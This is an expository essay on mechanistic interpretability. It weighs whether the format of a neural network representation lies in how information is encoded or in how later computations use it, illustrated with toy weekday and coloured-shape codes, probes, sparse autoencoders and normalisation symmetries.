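# What probing and feature decomposition establish about the format of neural network representations

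## What it means to ask about the format of an activation

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that tries to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs by studying the numbers it computes along the way. Many of its findings are about what those numbers represent. For example, a researcher might report that a pattern of numbers inside a language model represents Tuesday, or the subject of a sentence. Researchers often also claim that a representation takes a particular form, for example that the days of the week lie on a circle, or that the code for a phrase is built from the codes for its words. This second kind of claim is about format, and it is not obvious what would make such a claim true.

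### Activations and their consumers

Most of the networks discussed here are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), gives each token a vector (a list of numbers), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector that the network computes for a given input at one layer and one token position. It has hundreds of numbers in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. Researchers usually picture it as a point in a space with that many dimensions.

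Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) described this process in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, and much later work has adopted their description. Each layer computes something from the vector it receives and adds the result to that vector. At any depth, the vector is the sum of the original token embedding and everything the earlier layers have added. They call this sum the residual stream. A layer "reads" from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix, which can pick out some directions and ignore others, and "writes" to it by addition. An attention head, which moves information from one token position to another, often works with only 64 or 128 dimensions, so two heads can write to the stream without interfering. Whatever a layer writes stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it.

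A consumer of an activation is a later computation that takes the activation as input. The term has a history in the philosophy of mind. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) trace the idea that what a state represents depends both on what caused it and on the downstream systems that use it.

Because layers read from and write to the residual stream linearly, we can rotate the whole space and the model will behave exactly as before, as long as we rotate every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match. Elhage and colleagues therefore say that the residual stream has no privileged basis, so the 412th number in an activation need not mean anything by itself. The rotation preserves distances and angles between activations, which is one reason claims about format tend to be about geometry.

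### Content, vehicle and format

Philosophers of cognitive science distinguish a representation's content, vehicle and format, as *The Formats of Cognitive Representation* (Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani, 2023) explains. The content is what the representation is about. The vehicle is the physical or computational state that carries the content, such as printed shapes on a map, voltage ranges in a computer, or probably something like firing rates in a brain. The vehicle includes only properties that the system is sensitive to, so the colours on a paper map count but the type of paper does not. In a neural network, the vehicle might be a whole activation or a single direction in activation space.

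Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that interpretability researchers tend to use "feature" both for a neuron or direction inside the model and for a property of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. For questions about format, the relevant feature is the internal one, a direction or small subspace that researchers take to stand for one property. "Representation" also has a loose engineering sense, which covers any intermediate activation, and a stricter sense, which Williams and colleagues prefer. In the stricter sense, a representation must have the function of carrying information about something and so guiding what the system does.

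A representation's format is the form in which it presents its content. For example, a subway map shows stations as dots along a line, while a written list gives the same facts in sentences such as "Market comes after Harbour" and "Central comes after Market." To find how many stops lie between two stations, a reader can count dots on the map but has to combine sentences from the list. If two stations swap places, a small change to the map corrects all their relations at once, whereas the list may need several corrections.

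Scientists use this kind of difference to explain behaviour. Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani discuss the philosopher Elisabeth Camp's example of baboon troops, in which families outrank one another and females also have ranks within each family. When one animal's position changes, so do its relations to many others, and female baboons handle this well. Camp proposed that they represent the hierarchy in something like a tree diagram, because a sentence-like format would require many separate updates. However, Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani are wary of relying on such comparisons. Much of the character of maps and sentences comes from the conventions of the people who use them, and a network's internal formats may resemble neither.

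### Representing a structure and having that structure

Much of the confusion about format comes from one ambiguity, which Klein (2025) addresses in *What do Language Models Model?* by starting from data types in programming. Klein archived the draft but stood by its general argument. A list has an order, so a programmer can sort it, and adding an item always produces a different list. A set has members but no order, so sorting it makes no sense, and adding an item it already has changes nothing. Neither a list nor a set has to be about anything. On Klein's account, something is a list because of the operations it supports and what those operations leave unchanged.

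A graph, in mathematics, is a set of nodes joined by edges. A program can store a subway system as a graph, and the data type guarantees that adding a connection to an unrecorded station also adds the station. A photograph of a drawn graph can hold the same information, since a viewer could recover every node and edge from it. But it does not support the same operations. Someone can draw another line on the photograph, and nothing ensures that the line ends at a station. The photograph represents a graph but is not one, which Klein describes as the difference between "representing structure and representational structure".

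Klein grants that a transformer must in some sense represent facts about linguistic structure, because its output respects them so well. This doesn't show that its activations have that structure themselves. An activation might carry the information that "dog" is the subject of the verb in much the same way the photograph carries the information that two stations connect.

### Two codes for the days of the week

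Activations have metric structure when the distances between them correspond to distances or similarities between the things they represent. Two small codes illustrate the difference between having this structure and lacking it.

A one-hot code gives each day its own coordinate. Monday is $(1,0,0,0,0,0,0)$, Tuesday is $(0,1,0,0,0,0,0)$, and so on. Any two of these vectors differ in exactly two places, by 1 each time, so every pair of days is $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.414$ apart. A circle code instead places day number $k$ on a circle of radius 1, at

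$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi k}{7},\ \sin\frac{2\pi k}{7}\right).$$

The distance between two days that are $n$ steps apart on the calendar is then $2\sin(\pi n/7)$.

| Days apart | One-hot code | Circle code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.414 | 0.868 |
| 2 | 1.414 | 1.564 |
| 3 | 1.414 | 1.950 |

No pair is more than three days apart, because the week wraps round: Sunday is as close to Monday as Monday is to Tuesday. The circle code keeps the calendar's order of near and far, though not its proportions, since two days apart comes out at 1.8 times the distance of one day. (Measured along the circumference the proportions are exact.)

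Both codes give each of the seven days a different vector, and in both a single fixed matrix turns any day into the day two days later. That matrix is a rotation for the circle code and a permutation of the seven coordinates for the one-hot code. The codes differ in whether nearby days have nearby vectors, so calendar arithmetic does not require this metric structure. Which days count as nearby also depends on the purpose. A researcher interested in working hours would want Saturday close to Sunday and far from Friday, but the circle code places Saturday equally far from both.

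Rotating the one-hot code would hide its ones and zeros but leave the distance between any two days at 1.414, so inspecting individual coordinates is a poor way to tell which code a network has. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found the circle code in the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, with the days arranged in calendar order. How to interpret such circles is disputed. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) argue that the weekday codes they studied behave more like seven discrete states that happen to sit in a ring.

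### Two codes for coloured shapes

Compositional structure means that the representation of a whole is built in a regular way from reusable representations of its parts and their positions. Suppose a network has to represent one object, which is either red or blue and either a square or a triangle. A pair code assigns a separate vector to each of the four combinations. A sum code has a vector for each colour and a vector for each shape, and it represents an object by adding the two that apply. With red as $(1,0,0,0)$, blue as $(0,1,0,0)$, square as $(0,0,1,0)$ and triangle as $(0,0,0,1)$, the codes look like this:

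| Object | Pair code | Sum code |
|---|---|---|
| Red square | (1,0,0,0) | (1,0,1,0) |
| Red triangle | (0,1,0,0) | (1,0,0,1) |
| Blue square | (0,0,1,0) | (0,1,1,0) |
| Blue triangle | (0,0,0,1) | (0,1,0,1) |

In the sum code, changing a square to a triangle subtracts 1 from the third coordinate and adds 1 to the fourth, whatever the colour. Any three of the vectors therefore determine the fourth. For example, adding the blue square to the red triangle and subtracting the red square gives $(0,1,0,1)$, the blue triangle. The same calculation in the pair code gives $(-1,1,1,0)$, which doesn't represent any coloured shape. The sum code also needs fewer vectors, and the difference grows quickly with the number of colours and shapes. For ten of each, the pair code needs a hundred vectors and the sum code needs twenty.

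Distances in the sum code also reflect shared properties. Objects that share a colour or a shape are 1.414 apart and objects that share neither are 2 apart, while in the pair code any two different objects are 1.414 apart. But adding the vectors of two objects can lose track of which colour goes with which shape. A red square with a blue triangle adds up to $(1,1,1,1)$, and so does a red triangle with a blue square. Tensor product representations avoid this collision by multiplying each part's vector with a vector for its role before adding.

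Engels and colleagues draw a related contrast in statistical terms. They call a feature separable if it can be rotated and shifted so that it splits into statistically independent parts, and their example is the latitude and longitude of places. The sum code splits this way as long as colour and shape occur independently in the data. If most red things are squares, the colour and shape parts are no longer independent, even though the four vectors are the same. So a test on the distribution of activations and a test on how the code is built can disagree about the same network.

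### Probes, sparse autoencoders and interventions

Researchers have a trained network and many recorded activations, but no table of vectors like the ones above. They rely mainly on three tools.

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a property from activations. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) gives the example of showing a network pictures with and without cats, recording the activations, and training a classifier to tell which activations came from the cat pictures. A linear probe makes its prediction from weighted sums of the numbers in the activation, and a nonlinear probe adds one or more hidden layers. High accuracy means that the property is decodable from the activation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, cautions that high accuracy does not show that the model uses the information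 to produce an answer. High accuracy also does not identify the code, since a linear probe can predict the day from either of the day codes.

A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. Its motivation is that single neurons often respond to unrelated things. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, mention one that fires for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition: the network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each one over many neurons. A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this with an encoder and a decoder,

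$$h(\mathbf{z}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{z}\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{z}} = h(\mathbf{z})\mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}.$$

Here $\mathbf{z}$ is an activation with $d$ numbers and $h(\mathbf{z})$ is a much longer list of $m$ numbers, in which ReLU has replaced every negative value with zero. Each row of $\mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction in activation space. The reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{z}}$ is therefore a constant plus a weighted sum of directions from a dictionary of $m$ entries. Training minimises $\|\mathbf{z}-\hat{\mathbf{z}}\|_2^2 + \alpha\|h(\mathbf{z})\|_1$. The squared term penalises a poor reconstruction, and the term with $\alpha$ penalises the total size of the weights $h(\mathbf{z})$, which pushes most of them to zero. A larger $\alpha$ leaves fewer directions active and usually makes the reconstruction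 less accurate. Researchers then look at the inputs that activate each direction and try to say what it stands for.

In an intervention, researchers change an activation during a run and observe the effect on the output. A common form, activation patching, overwrites activations in one run with the corresponding ones from another. Engels and colleagues used prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Suppose a researcher replaces the activation at "Monday" with the activation at "Friday" from a matching prompt. If the model now favours "Sunday" over "Wednesday", the replaced activation makes a causal difference to the answer. The replacement can also be partial. Engels and colleagues overwrote only the position in the plane that contains the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average over all prompts, which tests one proposed vehicle rather than the whole activation.

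### What would make a format claim true

Chalmers observes that probing depends on information, meaning a correlation between activity and the state of the world, and not on use, meaning the role the activity then plays in the system. The same distinction applies to claims about format. Suppose a network's activations for the seven days form a perfect circle code, but every consumer only checks which of the seven points it has received. Nothing the network does afterwards depends on Monday being closer to Tuesday than to Thursday. Now suppose another network has a one-hot code, but every consumer first multiplies the activation by a 2 × 7 matrix that converts it into the circle code, and then works with the resulting distances. One can build the same pair of cases with the sum code and the pair code for coloured shapes.

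Someone could know every activation and every weight in both networks and still be unsure which of them represents the days in a metric format, or whether both do. So which facts make it true that an activation has a metric format, or a compositional one?

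## The view that format lies in how information is encoded

On the simplest view, an activation's format depends only on the encoding, the mapping from contents to activations. The network whose days form a perfect circle then has a metric format, even though its consumers only distinguish the seven points from one another. The network with the one-hot code has no metric format at that layer, but gains one a step later, when its consumers convert the activation into the circle code. How the original activation is used downstream doesn't affect its format, just as a subway map is still a map when nobody can use it.

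### Rules that relate structure to structure

*The Structure of Analog Representation* (Lee, Myers and Rabin, 2022) develops a careful version of this idea for analog representation. On its account, every representational system has vehicles, contents and an interpretation function, which maps vehicles to contents (the opposite direction to an encoding). The paper argues that the interpretation function makes a mercury thermometer analog and a digital one symbolic. The contents cannot explain the difference, since a hand clock and a digital clock both represent times of day. The vehicles cannot explain it either, since a spy tapping out Morse code and a geologist tapping out the pattern of a seismic wave could produce identical taps, and only the geologist's would be analog.

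On this view, format lies in the rules of the function that maps vehicles (the things that represent) to contents (what they represent). Two maps could each use 100 shades of red for 100 population densities. One mapmaker assigned each shade to a density separately, while the other followed a single rule, that darker shades stand for denser populations. Even if both maps pair the same shades with the same densities, Lee, Myers and Rabin count only the second as analog, because only its rule relates a structure among the vehicles (darker than) to a structure among the contents (denser than). They also treat being analog as a matter of degree, so a map whose rule has an exception at the two darkest shades is still almost entirely analog.

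In a footnote they separate their theory from theories of structural representation, which require that the relations between vehicles feed into further processing. Their own theory requires only that the relations occur in the rules. This is close to the encoding view, but they stay neutral about what rules are, and most of their examples are artefacts whose makers or users supply the rules. Nobody wrote the rules for a neural network. A language model begins by looking up each token's vector in a table with one row per token. If the rows for the seven days form a circle, the pairs of days and vectors are the same whether the model has one rule or seven separate entries. Which it has must therefore depend on some further fact. That fact might be the history of training, or it might be what later layers do with the vectors, in which case the view is no longer purely about encoding.

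### Homomorphisms and magnitudes

Maley, in *Structural Representation is Analog Representation*, argues that maps and mercury thermometers belong to the same type. Both preserve structure, and Maley makes this precise with the idea of a homomorphism, a mapping that preserves relations. Suppose a thermometer's column rises in steps of 1 cm, one step per degree. Then 20.2 °C and 20.7 °C both give 20 cm, and 22.1 °C gives 22 cm. If $m$ is the mapping from temperatures to heights, then

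$$a < b \ \Rightarrow\ m(a) \le m(b).$$

Two temperatures can produce the same column height, but a higher temperature never produces a lower column. An isomorphism is a homomorphism that is also one-to-one and, in this case, uses every height. This thermometer's mapping can't be an isomorphism, because a column that moves in 1 cm steps from 0 to 100 cm has only 101 heights for a continuous range of temperatures. Maley therefore prefers homomorphisms, whereas Lee, Myers and Rabin base their measures on isomorphism.

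Lee, Myers and Rabin also disagree with Maley about which relations qualify. Maley requires an ordering of magnitudes, which can be greater or smaller. Lee, Myers and Rabin object that a photograph represents hues by hues, though no hue is greater than another. Days of the week are like hues in this way, because they form a ring. But the number of steps between two days is a magnitude, and more steps always means a greater distance in the circle code, so the code seems to pass Maley's test as well.

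Maley, in *Structural and Analog Representation*, a short companion piece, describes this mirroring as a feature of the representation's format. Maley also wants to separate a representation from any computations that operate on it, which again sounds like the encoding view. However, the account covers only what type of representation something is, once we know that it is one. Homomorphisms are easy to find. The statue of Nikola Tesla in Maley's office, for example, probably warms and cools with the air without representing its temperature. For brains and language models, Maley thinks that researchers need independent grounds, including a state's downstream effects, for calling it a representation. So Maley does not hold that the right structure makes an activation a representation regardless of its effects.

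### The linear representation hypothesis

Interpretability researchers often talk as if the way information is encoded were enough to determine its format. For example, *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) describes decodable information as "merely represented" and treats its use by later computations as a separate matter. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) distinguish the concepts a model encodes from the structure it uses to encode them, and study the structure.

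The best-known claim of this kind is the linear representation hypothesis. Zhang and McCoy formalise it as

$$c_i = \mathrm{emb}(C_i), \qquad h = \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i.$$

Here $h$ is an activation, $C_1$ to $C_n$ are the concepts it encodes, and $c_i$ is the vector for concept $C_i$. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) gives an example in which the vector for "dogs" is $(2.0, -0.3)$, the vector for "jump" is $(0.6, 1.8)$, and the activation for "dogs jump" is their sum, $(2.6, 1.5)$. As a claim about format, the equation means that each concept contributes the same vector whatever else is present, so replacing "dogs" with "cats" shifts the activation by the same amount in every sentence. The sum code for coloured shapes also works this way. The equation relates the activation only to the concept vectors and does not mention a consumer.

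Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, tested additivity on an image model. They generated pictures of an elephant, of a pink ball and of the two together. The sum of the activations for the first two pictures approximated the activation for the third. In ten further examples, the summed activations matched those for the combined picture better than the activations for the two single pictures matched each other ($p < 10^{-5}$), while adding pixels gave no such advantage ($p \approx 0.88$). They also argue that if a network's activations preserve all the underlying features of its data, and its training task depends on all of them, the mapping from features to activations must be linear.

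The equation cannot be a complete account, though, because a plain sum has the same collisions as the sum code. Klindt and colleagues also treat "pink elephant" as the sum of "pink" and "elephant". If both sums were exact, an elephant with a pink ball would get the same activation as a pink elephant with a ball. Zhang and McCoy raise the same problem for sequences, since a plain sum gives 2, 1, 7 and 2, 7, 1 the same vector. Giving every combination its own vector, as the pair code does, would fix this, but a 7 in second place and a 7 in third would then have unrelated vectors.

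The name "linear representation hypothesis" also covers several different claims. The strong reading is that every feature is a direction in activation space. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, take circular codes for the days of the week as a counterexample. The weak reading, that some features are directions, is nearly impossible to refute. Lee and colleagues trace the hypothesis's popularity to *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage and colleagues, 2022), which stated that networks represent features as directions. They counted two new papers using the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

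Lee, Canby and colleagues suggest stating each claim for one model, layer, feature and dataset, and saying whether it concerns the formation of a representation or its use. On their definition of formation, which concerns only encoding, a feature is linearly represented if $Wh + b$ predicts it from the representation $h$ within a set error, for some matrix $W$ and vector $b$. But they treat formation and use as two legitimate questions and do not say that formation settles the format.

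Linear decodability is also a weaker property than being a sum of feature vectors. In the pair code for coloured shapes, adding the first two coordinates gives 1 for red objects and 0 for blue ones, so a linear decoder recovers colour perfectly. Yet the code for a coloured shape is not the sum of a colour vector and a shape vector. Someone who holds the encoding view has to say which of these properties a claim about format describes.

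### Why the encoding might be enough

One argument for the view is that an encoding can explain why some tasks are easy before any consumer has attempted them. Suppose a new consumer must learn to tell red from blue and is trained only on squares, with equally many of each colour. It scores an object by a weighted sum of the four coordinates, with weights that start at zero. In the sum code, it learns a positive weight for the first coordinate and an equal negative weight for the second, so it also scores red triangles above zero and blue triangles below. In the pair code, triangles use the second and fourth coordinates, which were zero throughout training, so the weights on those coordinates stay at zero and both triangles score zero.

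Lee, Myers and Rabin give a similar explanation of why analog systems are easy to learn. A reader who knows a few shades and the rule about darkness has more or less mastered the population map, while someone learning a code of 100 random inkblots for 100 fruits has to memorise every pair. (The inkblots are easier to change one at a time.) How easy a code is to learn seems to be a fact about the code that holds before any learning starts, but the explanation assumes that the learner doesn't store a separate answer for every object. A learner that did would need to see all four coloured shapes in either code.

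Another argument for the encoding view is that one representation can have several consumers. Every later layer of a transformer can read the same residual stream. One consumer might only check whether a day falls on the weekend, while another computes the day after next. If format depended on use, the same vector could have two formats at once. The encoding view gives it one format, which helps explain how both consumers can extract different information from it. This is tidier but not decisive, since a defender of the use view can accept that an activation has different formats for different consumers.

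Researchers can also freeze a trained network, attach a new consumer, such as a probe, and find structure that was already there. Lee, Canby and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Nanda and colleagues of OthelloGPT, a small transformer trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Linear probes trained to distinguish black stones from white ones reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes trained to distinguish the current player's stones from the opponent's reached 99% at the fourth of seven layers. The network was the same in both cases, and the probes did not affect its weights, which suggests that they discovered the structure rather than created it. However, OthelloGPT's own later layers may have used that structure, and training may have produced it for that reason. A structure that no consumer in the original network uses would therefore be clearer evidence for the encoding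 view.

In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) distinguish between what information a state carries, whether that information is useful, whether its format is usable, and whether the system uses it. A state could therefore hold relevant information in an easily decodable format and still play no part in behaviour. This makes format a matter of encoding, with two qualifications. They regard different notions of representation as suited to different research projects, and they say that a format is usable only relative to assumptions about the decoder. For example, an encrypted file represents its original contents only for someone who has the key and the means to use it.

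### If any structure will do

The encrypted file example raises the most serious objection to the view, which is that we can define a relation among vectors to match any relation among their contents, as long as there are enough distinct vectors. For example, we can assign any seven distinct vectors to the days of the week in any order and call two vectors "adjacent" whenever their days are adjacent. The assignment then preserves adjacency by definition. Maley does the same with temperatures, representing 0 °C by a height of 12 cm, 1 °C by 44 cm and 2 °C by 5 cm, and then defining an order of heights to match. Lee, Myers and Rabin call the claim that some isomorphism exists between vehicles and contents "almost trivial". If a format claim required only such an isomorphism, the one-hot code would be as metric as the circle code.

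Fixing the relation in advance is an obvious repair, but it requires choosing between simple relations. Seven days can be assigned to seven evenly spaced points on a circle in 5,040 ways, and only 14 of them put calendar neighbours next to each other, so finding one of those 14 in a network is informative. But in 42 of the arrangements, including those 14, moving one day forward is always the same rotation. In the other 28, each day's step is two or three places round the circle. A code with steps of two places preserves the calendar's arithmetic but not its distances, since Monday's nearest neighbours are Thursday and Friday. Requiring the relation to be simple doesn't determine which of the two matters.

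### Who decides what is simple

Lee, Myers and Rabin consider a thermometer that preserves a contrived relation, "schwarmer than", on which 92 °C is schwarmer than 70 °C, which is schwarmer than 80 °C. They offer two replies without choosing between them. The first is that only natural relations count, such as being warmer, so the strange thermometer isn't analog. The second is that it is as analog as any other thermometer and only seems otherwise because of the relations humans happen to use. Maley gives something like the first reply and identifies the natural relations with the ordering of magnitudes.

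This view is hard to apply to an activation. A column of mercury is taller at higher temperatures, but a computer stores each coordinate of an activation as a string of bits, more like the display of a digital thermometer. Activations have distances between them only when we describe the hardware as adding and multiplying numbers. That description is surely the right one for a neural network, but the reason seems to be that the network works by adding and multiplying.

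Researchers often count a map as simple if it is linear, which can be far too permissive. One 2 × 7 matrix turns the one-hot code into the circle code, and others turn it into any other arrangement of seven points in a plane, because each column of the matrix is the position of one day. The same is true whenever the seven activations are linearly independent, which is easy to achieve in a space with thousands of dimensions. Held-out tests can rule out some of these fits. Similar worries arise about how much freedom to give an alignment map. Baker and colleagues point out that, for brains, linear decoding may also be too strict, since single neurons can compute nonlinear functions, or too lax, since sparse connections may prevent a neuron from reading every direction.

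Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that researchers should state which transformations they count as changes of description. Distances and angles remain part of the claim if only rotations, reflections and shifts count, but not if every invertible linear map does. Yao and colleagues hold that the architecture limits this choice. An attention head compares a query vector and a key vector through their dot product. Multiplying the matrix that produces the queries by any invertible matrix $\Lambda$, and the matrix that produces the keys by $\Lambda^{-\top}$, leaves every dot product the same. Distances between queries can then change while the model computes the same function, so Yao and colleagues deny that those distances are properties of the model. This change does not affect the residual stream, although an argument for the rival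 view starts from rescaling the stream itself.

The architecture gives the encoding view a better basis than the analyst's taste for ruling out some structures, regardless of which ones the trained network uses. But it rules them out through the operations that consumers of the representation perform. Distances between queries, for example, don't count because the next step only takes dot products between queries and keys.

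## The view that format lies in what later computations do

If the operations of consumers determine which distances count, perhaps format depends on those operations and not on the encoding. This view reverses the classification of the two networks that represent days of the week. The network with the one-hot code has a metric format, because its consumers work with distances between days, and the network with the circle code does not.

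Few philosophers hold the view in its pure form. Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani come close, although they class their own account as a theory about vehicles.

### Computational profiles

Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani identify a format with a "computational profile", meaning the constraints on how a system can transform its vehicles. Inner constraints limit the values one vehicle can take, and outer constraints are the limits one vehicle's value places on the values of others. They compare these to the constraints on an action figure's moving parts. A leg might swing freely or click between three positions (an inner constraint), and in a cheap figure moving one leg may also move the other (an outer constraint). We can describe these constraints without knowing which character the figure depicts.

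Their main example is the place cells of the hippocampus, neurons that fire when an animal is at a particular location. Neuroscientists often say that these cells help form a "cognitive map". Cells for neighbouring places tend to activate one another, but they do not sit next to each other in the brain. The inner constraints are the firing rates that downstream cells respond to differently, and the outer constraints are the probabilities that activity in one cell leads to activity in another. This profile would suit any task that involves points in a space of relations, and there is some evidence that the brain also uses the system for "distances" between abstract concepts. Calling the system a map obscures the fact that the links between cells are probabilistic and that the format can serve tasks unrelated to physical space.

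Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani want the notion of format to explain what content and vehicle do not, namely which manipulations a system can perform on its representations and why some tasks take it less time or energy than others. For example, the brain may compress a detailed memory of an event into a gist, in a format with fewer possible values and fewer dimensions of variation, and then fill in the missing details from general knowledge at recall. This would reduce the storage needed and explain why remembering is partly reconstruction. If formats explained nothing of this kind, Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani would be willing to give up the notion. They also think that how finely to divide formats depends on the purpose of the explanation, so they expect there to be many formats, with fuzzy boundaries.

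Because they locate format in what later computations do, Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani distrust models drawn from sentences and pictures. In *Frames of Discovery and the Formats of Cognitive Representation*, they argue that public representations have readers who interpret them, whereas the processes that use representations inside a brain or network respond mechanically. Their online summary of the paper gives a case where the comparison did harm. In 1988, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks were the wrong model of the mind because human thought is compositional and compositionality requires a language-like format. David Chalmers replied in 1993 that other formats might also support compositional thought. For interpretability, this means an activation that looks nothing like a sentence could still support compositional processing. Sentences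 and pictures can suggest a first hypothesis about format, but a description of the computational profile has to replace it.

### Defining a format by its operations

Klein's account of data types is a more austere version of the same idea. Klein quotes a programming textbook on pairs, which the language Lisp builds with an operation called cons and takes apart with two others, car and cdr. The textbook never says what a pair is made of. It requires only that, for any $x$ and $y$,

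$$\text{if } z = \mathrm{cons}(x,y), \text{ then } \mathrm{car}(z)=x \text{ and } \mathrm{cdr}(z)=y.$$

Any three procedures that meet this condition will work. A programmer could even avoid using a stored data structure by having cons return a procedure that gives $x$ when called with 1 and $y$ when called with 2.

Applied to the coloured shapes, this has a surprising consequence. Write a colour as $(1,0)$ for red or $(0,1)$ for blue, and a shape as $(1,0)$ for square or $(0,1)$ for triangle. In the sum code, cons puts the two lists side by side, car returns the first two coordinates and cdr returns the last two. In the pair code, which has a separate vector for every combination, cons multiplies each colour number by each shape number. The other operations are

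$$\mathrm{car}(z)=(z_1+z_2,\ z_3+z_4), \qquad \mathrm{cdr}(z)=(z_1+z_3,\ z_2+z_4).$$

The vector for a red triangle is $(0,1,0,0)$, and these formulas recover $(1,0)$ for red and $(0,1)$ for triangle. Both codes satisfy the textbook's condition, so if these are the only operations a network performs, both are pairs in Klein's sense. On the encoding view, only the sum code is compositional.

Klein also allows for derived formats, which programmers build out of simpler ones by adding operations and guarantees. The map-like format of some brain representations, for example, should probably be understood as derived from more basic operations of neurons. The one-hot network fits this description too. Its basic format is a set of seven switches, and its consumers build a metric format on top. (Klein goes on to argue from the invariants of transformers that they support at most list-like formats.)

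The sum code and the pair code do differ in how much computation cons takes, since one requires only placing numbers side by side and the other requires multiplication. *Informational equivalence but computational differences?* (Waszek, 2023) reconstructs an account by Herbert Simon, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, in which such differences are central. Simon was responding to a dispute about mental images. In 1971, Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler had shown people pairs of drawings and asked whether one object was a rotated version of the other. The time people took to say yes grew in proportion to the angle between the objects, as if they were turning an image in their heads. Simon proposed defining the form of a representation by the operations it makes fast, so that response times could reveal the form directly.

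Simon calls two representations informationally equivalent if each can be constructed from the other, and computationally equivalent if, in addition, drawing the same conclusions from each takes about the same amount of computation. Waszek illustrates the difference with a university that shelves its paper files by student number. Finding a file by number takes about as long with thousands of students as with three, but finding one by name means going through the shelves, which takes longer with more students. Shelving by name would make that search quick but make inserting new files tedious. The archivists could also keep the files in numerical order and write an alphabetical index. The administrators upstairs could then get files by name without knowing that the shelves hadn't been reordered. For Simon, the archive would then provide an alphabetical representation, whatever order the files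 are in.

The one-hot and circle codes are also informationally equivalent, but they differ in what a simple consumer can detect. Suppose the consumer checks whether a weighted sum of the coordinates exceeds a threshold. Given the right weights, it can pick out any of the 128 possible sets of days from the one-hot code. With the circle code, it can pick out only the days on one side of a straight line. That allows 44 sets, which are the empty set, the whole week and the 42 shorter runs of consecutive days. So it can detect the weekend, but not "Monday, Wednesday or Friday". However, the circle code uses two numbers instead of seven, and a weighted sum that peaks at Monday automatically falls with distance from Monday in the weekly cycle.

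### Stretching activations without changing the output

If we squash the circle into an ellipse, the distances between days change, but straight lines can still separate the same 44 sets of days from the rest. This is an example of a general argument against treating distances as part of a format.

Let $h$ be an activation and let the next layer multiply it by a matrix $W$. Choose any invertible matrix $A$, change the network so that it produces $Ah$ instead of $h$, and replace $W$ with $WA^{-1}$. The next layer then computes

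$$(WA^{-1})(Ah) = Wh,$$

which is what it computed before. Take

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}10 & 0\\ 0 & 0.1\end{pmatrix}$$

and three activations, $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. At first, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ are both at a distance of 1 from $(0,0)$. After the change they are at $(10,0)$ and $(0,0.1)$, so the two equal distances have become 10 and 0.1. If the next layer used to add 3 times the first coordinate to 2 times the second, it now uses weights of 0.3 and 20, and the three activations still produce 0, 3 and 2.

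A proponent of the use view will conclude that the original distances were never part of the format, since the network behaves identically without them. An encoding theorist could insist that the two networks behave alike but have different formats. Adding 0.1 to the second coordinate does raise the output by 0.2 in the original network and by 2 in the altered one. But nothing adds 0.1 to that coordinate in an ordinary run, so a difference in format that shows up only when someone intervenes would not help to explain what either network ordinarily does.

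### What normalisation and nonlinearities rule out

The encoding theorist's better reply is that the next layer of a real transformer usually cannot undo an arbitrary $A$. Before each block reads the residual stream, a normalisation step rescales the activation. The common version, RMS normalisation, divides the activation by the root mean square of its coordinates and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned number called a gain. We can fold the gains and a constant factor into the next weight matrix, so that the normalisation step only divides each vector by its length.

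The points $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ already have length 1, so normalisation doesn't change them. If we apply $A$ first, they become $(10,0)$ and $(0,0.1)$, and normalisation turns them back into $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. The next layer still multiplies by $A^{-1}$, so it works with $(0.1,0)$ and $(0,10)$, which are a tenth and ten times the correct size. Removing $A^{-1}$ from the next layer would fix these two points but not others. For example, $(1,1)$ should normalise to about $(0.71,0.71)$ but would become about $(1,0.01)$. A single matrix can undo the change for every activation only if $A$ multiplies all lengths by the same factor. The only matrices that do this are rotations and reflections, with or without a uniform change of scale.

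Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) prove the positive half of this in *SliceGPT*, a paper on compressing language models. For any rotation or reflection $Q$,

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(Qx) = Q\,\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x).$$

Rotating the whole stream, as Elhage and colleagues describe, leaves the outputs unchanged even with normalisation in place. Ashkboos and colleagues compress a model by rotating the stream so that its main directions of variation line up with coordinates, then deleting the coordinates that vary least. The deletion changes the outputs, but Llama-2 70B kept 99% of its performance on standard tasks after losing up to 25% of its parameters.

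Rotations preserve distances, and an overall change of scale preserves the ratios between distances. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) includes that scale factor in its description of the residual stream's symmetries. If Monday is closer to Tuesday than to Thursday in the residual stream of a model with RMS normalisation, rotating the stream or changing its overall scale will not reverse that.

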